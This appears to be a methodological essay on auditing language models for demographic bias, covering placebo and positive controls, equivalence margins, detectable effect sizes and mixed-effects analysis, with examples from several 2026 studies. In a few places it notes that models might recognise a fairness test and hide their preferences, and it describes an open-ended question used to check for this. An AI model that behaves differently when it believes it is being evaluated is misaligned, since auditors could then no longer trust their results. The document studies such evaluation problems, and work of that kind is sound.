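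When the models ranked four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, they called every comparison a tie. They also tied every time when the applicants had the same race and gender and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, so the models may simply have noticed that the applications were otherwise the same. Without this control, it would have been easy to read the ties on race as proof that the models were fair, or that they recognised the test and hid their preferences.

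The researchers therefore relied on rankings of applications that differed in quality. Across these rankings, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. They also ran a placebo version in which all the names signalled the same race and gender and the "groups" were arbitrary.

None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the 0.090-point difference in the aid study. For hiring, additional data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the 0.067 positions reported in the aid study. The ranking results for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

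To check that the method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method estimated a disparity of 0.48 positions when the true one was 0.50, and 0.08 when it was 0.10, though the smaller estimate wasn't clearly different from zero. This positive control shows that the method can find large biases, but it doesn't show that the method can find ones as small as those in the aid study.

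An application's position in the list seemed to matter at least as much as race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two wasn't statistically clear.

The researchers also nearly reported a false effect themselves. In a smaller test of reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the test had paired them with different applications from the White applicants. Comparing the groups on the same applications reduced the effect of the wording to about 0.01. This was the same problem as placing an irrelevant sentence unevenly between groups, except that here the rest of the application differed.

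### Words and clauses added to benchmarks

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* asks whether a fairness benchmark gives the same results when its texts mention a second attribute, for example when "a man" becomes "a Black man". In one task, the model chooses among several answers, and a higher F1 score means better performance. Adding "Black" raised the average score of five models, while the irrelevant word "standing" barely moved it, but the averages hide large differences between the models:

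| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Three models account for nearly all of the effect of "Black". In Qwen3-235B, "standing" had a slightly larger effect. The effect of "White" is harder to judge because "standing" moved the scores by up to 0.036, and "White" clearly exceeded that only in DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat. Testing more irrelevant words would better show how much the score normally varies.

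A higher score here means that the models chose the correct answer more often when the text mentioned that someone was Black, not that they favoured Black people. The control shows that adding just any adjective doesn't produce this improvement, but it can't show why the improvement happened. One possible reason is that the word made the fairness issue more obvious.

The irrelevant-word control also covers only one of the benchmark's four tasks. In another, models continue a text and GPT-5.2 scores the result for bias from 0 to 100. Adding "White" raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat by 9.5 points. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant word on this task, so some of the increase could come from adding any word at all.

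Irrelevant additions can also change which model looks more biased, as happened when Selvam and colleagues added clauses to WinoGender. Even if each model has been shown to have some gender bias, a claim that one is less biased than another therefore needs its own control, which checks whether the ranking stays the same across several irrelevant additions.

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki et al., January 2026 revision) found negative sentiment in sentences about White people. A control word would also be useful here. It would show whether any adjective has the same effect, but not whether the oddness of "White" causes it.

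### Trust in a "verified source"

Irrelevant text can also serve as a control in tests of biases unrelated to demographics. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer when shown a note that a "verified source" supports a wrong one. Seven of eight models did so on roughly 45% to 88% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

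Kumar and Chopra then looked for the cause inside five models with downloadable weights. They recorded each model's internal activity with and without a source's endorsement and calculated the average difference. When they added this difference to the model's activity on a prompt without any source, it sometimes switched to the wrong answer. For a placebo, they repeated the procedure with a plain factual note, padded to the same length, in place of the note that endorsed a wrong answer. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong:

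| Model | Source's endorsement | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.7% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.6% | 1.5% |

The source had a much larger effect in the first four models. For Gemma, a rerun with the same settings gave only 1.7%, about the same as the placebo, and Kumar and Chopra don't count it as a reliable effect. The figures for the source also somewhat overstate its effect, because they come from the setting that worked best for each model.

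This placebo applies to the experiment on internal activity, not to the 45% to 88% of answers that changed when the models read the note. As a control for that result, Kumar and Chopra kept the wrong answer the same and varied how authoritative the note sounded. In all five models, a cautious suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most. The authority of the source therefore matters, but mentioning a wrong answer at all could still explain some of the effect.

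### Which findings held up

Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models short biographies from the Bias in Bios collection and found that the models shifted away from "professor" for women. This was the clearest demographic finding that held against both of their controls, a paraphrase and the fixed sentence. The shift was about 0.5 log-odds against either control, and it was similar in both models and in two separate sets of 4,472 and 1,724 biographies.

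| Finding | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender changes medical advice (MedPerturb) | Paraphrase, fixed sentence | No larger effect detected; direction untested |
| Colourful language changes medical advice (MedPerturb) | Paraphrase | Survived in the smaller Llama model only |
| GPT-2 refuses Asian men pain treatment more often (Q-Pain) | Paraphrase, fixed sentence | In doubt, but not explained away |
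| Race and gender affect decisions (DiscrimEval) | Paraphrase | No larger effect detected in Llama; direction untested |
| Ranking reverses an advantage for minorities | Hobby, same-group names | Reversal not found in three new domains |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 rates women as less urgent (*EQUITRIAGE*) | New name, identity removed | Direction survived; flip rate did not |
| "Black" changes a benchmark score | "standing" | Survived in three of five models |
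| Women are less likely to be labelled professors (Bias in Bios) | Paraphrase, fixed sentence | Survived |
| A source's endorsement causes wrong answers | Neutral note | Survived in four of five models |

The professor result had two advantages over the re-analyses that found nothing: thousands of texts and a signed test. A rough calculation shows how much these matter. For Qwen3-32B, the unsigned JSD test on 4,472 biographies gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 7.9. Test statistics grow with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 biographies it would typically be

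7.9 × √(100 / 4,472) ≈ 1.2

This gives a p-value of about 0.12. The signed regression had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which corresponds to a test statistic above 21. With 100 biographies, the statistic would be about 3.2 and the p-value below 0.001. An audit the size of MedPerturb would therefore probably have missed this gender bias if it used only the JSD, and found it if it used a signed test on the same texts.

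## What a zero or non-zero result means

A finished test gives the auditor an attribute effect and a control effect. An estimator is judged by the false control effect, which is the part of the model's response to an irrelevant sentence that the estimator counts as an effect of the attribute. The response can be large and still harmless, as with the shop sentence that lowered every score by 0.08.

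### Four possible outcomes

| Control effect | Attribute effect | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Present | The model responds to the attribute, or to something that changes with it and that the control doesn't imitate |
| Zero | Absent | Any attribute effect on these texts is too small to matter, provided the method can detect effects of that size |
| Not zero | Present | Some or all of the effect may be false, and only a clear excess over the control supports a real one |
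| Not zero | Absent | Nothing yet, because a false effect may be hiding a real one in the opposite direction |

The first row is the best case for someone reporting a bias, but the oddness of "White president" could still explain the result. A sentence about a shop can't reproduce that oddness, so a zero for the shop sentence doesn't rule it out. The last row describes what happens when uneven placement adds 0.04 to the women's average and a real bias takes 0.04 away.

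"Zero" and "absent" here mean that the auditor has shown that the effect is smaller than a stated margin. An effect that merely failed to reach significance doesn't belong in any row.

### Why "not significant" is not "zero"

A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful effect, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test to tell these apart. The auditor first chooses a margin below which an effect would be too small to matter, then tests the claim that the effect is above the margin and the claim that it is below minus the margin. If the auditor can reject both claims at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect is within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

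Suppose an estimator reports a false gender effect of 0.004 and the margin is 0.01. The conclusion depends on the standard error:

| Standard error | p-value for "the effect is zero" | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.18 | −0.001 to 0.009 | Within the margin |
| 0.010 | 0.69 | −0.012 to 0.020 | Inconclusive |
| 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Real, but within the margin |

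The third result is the most precise evidence that the false effect is small, but an auditor who looked only at the p-values would see it as a failure. The same auditor might find the second result the most reassuring, although it is compatible with a false effect of 0.02.

No universal rule sets the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect of interest. For a control, I would also relate it to the attribute effect the auditor wants to defend. A false effect of 0.01 could explain a third of a gender effect of 0.03, but all of a gender effect of 0.01.

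*The Audit Decides the Verdict* shows how much the amount of data matters. For hiring, the researchers wanted to rule out a difference between Black and White applicants as large as 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking effect in the earlier aid study. With 150 sets of four applications, they estimated a difference of 0.022, but the 95% interval, from −0.090 to 0.134, was too wide to rule this out. After they added 600 sets, the estimate was 0.008 and the 90% interval ended at 0.052, inside the 0.067 margin.

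The result for ratings is harder to interpret. The estimate of 0.047 points passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.090, but its 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, excluded zero. The margin was the size of the previously published effect, so passing the test means only that the new effect is smaller than the old one, not that it is negligible.

The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the data, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021), which treats placebo tests as equivalence tests, describes having to set the margin in advance as the approach's main shortcoming. An auditor who didn't set one in advance can still report the narrowest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the table, that margin is about 0.009 for the first row and 0.020 for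 the second. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out but don't show that the remaining effects are unimportant.

### The smallest detectable effect

Before treating a missing attribute effect as informative, the auditor should work out how large an effect the test could have found. For a paired test with N pairs, the smallest effect it will usually detect is approximately

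(z for the significance threshold + z for the power) / √N

in standard deviations of the within-pair differences. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of that size. The DiscrimEval re-analysis by Yang and colleagues had 70 pairs and a one-sided threshold of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which corresponds to a z of 2.69. For 80% power, the second z is 0.84, so the result is

(2.69 + 0.84) / √70 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations

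If the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the test would reliably detect only average effects of at least 0.042. It would miss an effect of 0.032 about half the time. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the same threshold and power would take about 310 pairs.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) stresses that equivalence tests need enough data too. If the true effect is exactly zero and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the auditor needs about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.01. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed.

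### How a zero can mislead

A large sample doesn't help much if the model gives nearly every text the same answer. In the medical triage test, the smaller Llama model classified 99 of the 100 original patients as needing resources such as lab tests. Yang and colleagues used simulations to test which measures still work in such cases. They started from the model's real log-odds for each question and added random noise to create a "paraphrase" and a "swap". They also added an extra random effect to the swap and controlled its size. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted how often each test detected the extra effect.

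When 99 out of 100 answers were the same, mutual information and the phi coefficient never detected an effect, however large it was. The JSD still detected effects because it uses probabilities. On the question about visiting a clinic, where 89% of the original answers were "yes", the JSD detected moderate effects almost every time. The flip rate detected them in only about 5% of simulations, which is the same as its intended false-alarm rate.

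The simulation may exaggerate this gap because it drew a single random answer from each pair of probabilities, which adds noise to the flip rate but not to the JSD. The actual triage test took the majority of three answers. But the same thing happened with real biographies. In the smaller set of 1,724, swapping the gender didn't change significantly more of Qwen3-8B's answers than paraphrasing did (p = 0.093), while the JSD test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

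To spot these problems, the auditor should report how often the model gives each answer and how many texts could have shown a change. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original text and ten to each edited one. The 20 answers differed in as few as 7 of the 100 cases, so the other 93 contributed nothing to that test.

A result near zero can also come from opposite changes that cancel. In one task in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, models judged whether a text contained bias or stereotypes. Adding "White" changed the F1 score by 0.002 for Llama 3.3 70B and by zero for Qwen3-8B. But Llama got 21% of its previously correct answers wrong and 22% of its previously wrong answers right. Qwen3-8B changed none of its answers, so only its result means that the word didn't affect them. Counting the changes in each direction distinguishes the two cases.

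Effects can also cancel out across models and controls, as they did across models for the irrelevant word "standing", which raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Bots and colleagues warn that combining several negative controls into one estimate can suggest there is no bias even when individual controls show some. Auditors should therefore report the separate results alongside any average.

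A model that recognises the test may behave differently from usual, so a zero result might not hold outside the audit. To check for this, the auditor can ask the model in a separate session what the request was for, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did. The question has to be open-ended. In that paper, models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options for 74% of placebo rankings, which contained no demographic contrast, but gave that answer for only 5% when they replied in their own words.

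Small effects are easy to overinterpret, as in *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). Basu and Chakraborty tested eleven models on decisions in ten domains and estimated a noise floor of 5% from texts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Changing names and other demographic details altered at most 4.7% of decisions in any domain, so they inferred that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective.

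Each of those percentages is based on about 110 decisions, so a true rate of 10% would be compatible with the highest one. A flip rate also doesn't measure whether the changes went mostly against one group. Even strong evidence that the rate is zero wouldn't show that safeguards were the cause.

Their power calculation also seems too optimistic. They report that 50 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% flip rate. But at least six of the 50 texts must flip for the exact test they describe to give a significant result, and with a true rate of 10%, that happens only about 38% of the time.

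### The sentences are a sample

A zero for one irrelevant sentence may not hold for others. Psychologists call this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-evaluates *GSM-Symbolic*, describes this fallacy as treating particular language materials as if they were the only ones of interest. An auditor who tests one sentence on thousands of texts learns a lot about that sentence but little about irrelevant sentences in general.

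Suppose irrelevant sentences don't change the estimated gender effect on average, but individual sentences shift it up or down with a standard deviation of 0.015. An auditor tests one of them on 1,000 texts, and the change varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The usual standard error is 0.05/√1,000 ≈ 0.0016, so the auditor will find a "significant" false effect about 84% of the time. That result is correct for the chosen sentence but wrong as a claim about irrelevant sentences in general, and testing more texts won't fix this.

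With k sentences spread over N texts, the standard error should be

√(0.015² / k + 0.05² / N)

For twenty sentences and 1,000 texts, this is about 0.0037. Using 10,000 texts would reduce it only to about 0.0034, while using 100 sentences with 1,000 texts would reduce it to about 0.0022.

A mixed-effects model, which estimates average effects along with how much they vary between texts and sentences, can do this calculation from the data of the crossed design:

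score = a + b × g + c × s + d × g × s + text terms + sentence terms + error

Here g is ½ for a woman and −½ for a man, and s is 1 if the irrelevant sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient b is the gender effect without the sentence, c is the average reaction to the sentence, and d is the average change in the gender effect when the sentence is added. The sentence terms let the reaction and the change in the gender effect vary between sentences, and the text terms let the baseline score and the gender effect vary between texts.

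*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test questions and prompt wordings as random samples, so that the results apply to other questions and wordings the researcher might have drawn. It treats the choice of model as fixed, because researchers usually pick models deliberately and don't want to generalise to all models.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises that if a condition varies within an item, its effect may need to vary between items too. In the crossed design, each sentence appears with both genders, so the analysis should let the gender gap, as well as the baseline score, vary between sentences.

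A simpler option is to give each sentence its own set of texts, compute one value of d per sentence, and run a t-test on those values. With twenty sentences, the test has twenty observations, no matter how many texts the auditor scored. Leaving out each sentence in turn also helps show whether the result depends heavily on any one of them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did this with names and found that removing any one of the 40 changed the main estimates by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

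### Testing the test

An auditor should run the procedure on cases with a known answer before trusting a zero or non-zero result. Yang and colleagues did this with the patient descriptions from their triage experiment. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, which was 84 and 96 percentage points higher than with paraphrases. All five unsigned measures were significant for both models.

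The negative control was the same question with one year added to the patient's age. In the smaller model, this change had no significantly larger effect than a paraphrase on four of the five measures. The fifth, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also compares answer probabilities, had a p-value of 0.046. That isn't alarming, because five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time.

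The simulations provided another negative control. When the swap had no extra effect, the tests wrongly detected one in an average of 4.3% of simulations, close to the intended 5%, and no test exceeded 7.5%. The average slightly understates the false-positive rate because it includes mutual information and the phi coefficient in the case where they could never detect anything.

Both checks on real texts are quite easy to pass. An edit that reverses the right answer has a far larger effect than any plausible bias, and the models were so sure of the patient's gender that small edits rarely changed their answers. A harder negative control would add a year to the patient's age and then ask the triage questions themselves.

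A positive control should also include effects about as large as those the audit is looking for. For example, Basu and Chakraborty describe a test for ruling out random changes that requires "wins" in more than 55% of texts. A text counts as a win if swapping a feature changes the decision and does so more often than 20 random word substitutions do on average. The highest flip rate in any domain was 22.6%, so the test as defined could never confirm effects of the size they report. Yet a positive control in which 87% of the answers changed would still pass.

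Planting small artificial effects in the results avoids this problem. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* recovered a planted disparity of 0.25 rank positions as 0.19, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.25, and one of 0.05 as 0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The method could therefore detect the larger disparity, but a result near zero provides little evidence about the smaller one.

Positive controls also reveal errors that shrink every effect. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls can be poor at detecting such errors. An estimator that halves all effects still returns zero for an irrelevant change, but it reports a planted effect of 0.04 as 0.02.

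### When the control is not zero

Sometimes a control result is non-zero only because the measure averages above zero even when there is no effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that its absolute effect size averages about 0.09 for 100 simulated respondents when two runs differ only by random variation. A control value of 0.09 on that scale therefore isn't evidence of a false effect.

If the control shows a false effect, how much doubt it casts on the main result depends on its size and direction. Suppose the estimator finds a gender effect of 0.02 after an irrelevant change. A reported gender effect of 0.03 is then doubtful, while an effect of 0.20 or one in the opposite direction is harder to attribute to the same error. But Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a small error in the control can accompany a large error in the main comparison. For instance,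 a control sentence that adds ten ordinary words may produce a much smaller false effect than one unusual adjective does.

The auditor should test the difference between the two effects instead of checking which is significant. Suppose the gender effect is 0.020 and the control effect is 0.012, each with an independent standard error of 0.009. Only the gender effect is significant at the 5% level, which looks like the first row of the table of outcomes. But the difference is 0.008 with a standard error of about 0.013, so there is no good evidence that gender had a larger effect than the control.

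It is tempting to subtract the control effect and report what remains as the true attribute effect. Let a be the true attribute effect, e₁ the error in measuring it, and e₂ the error in the control. Then

(a + e₁) − e₂ = a + (e₁ − e₂)

so the subtraction gives the right answer only if the two errors are equal. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call the corresponding assumption in epidemiology "additive equi-confounding". The individual causes of the error may differ as long as their totals match. If "Black" and "standing" both lengthen the text but one sounds odder in that position, the totals probably won't match.

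The result also depends on the scale. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) argues that equal errors are more plausible when both comparisons use the same outcome, as they usually do in a text audit. But errors that are equal in log-odds may be unequal in probability. Suppose a model gives a text a probability of 0.881, inserting any word adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and the attribute adds another 0.5. In log-odds, subtracting the control gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. In probability, the attribute word raises the score by 0.072 and the control word raises it by 0.043, so subtracting the control gives 0.029, although the attribute alone would have added 0.043.

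Subtracting the control's effect also makes the result depend on which control word was used. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, adding "White" raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score by 0.016, while adding "standing" lowered it by 0.036. The adjusted effect of "White" is therefore 0.052, and more than two thirds of that comes from the drop with "standing". With a neutral word that left the score unchanged, the adjusted effect would have been 0.016. An auditor who subtracts should average the signed effects of several control words and report the unadjusted effect as well.

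### What to report

Readers can only judge a control if they know what it was meant to detect. In the review of 184 epidemiological papers cited by Bots and colleagues, 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias that the negative control was for. A report on an irrelevant-sentence test should include:

- the error that the control is meant to detect, and why the control should share it with the attribute comparison
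- every irrelevant sentence, how the auditor screened it, and where and how often it appears for each attribute value and label
- the model version, its settings, and the number of runs per text
- how often the model gave each answer to the original texts
- signed and unsigned effects with confidence intervals, for the attribute, the control and the difference between them
- the equivalence margin, when the auditor chose it, and the smallest effect the test could detect
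- the results of the positive control, including one with a small planted effect
- separate results for each sentence and each model, and the total number of tests
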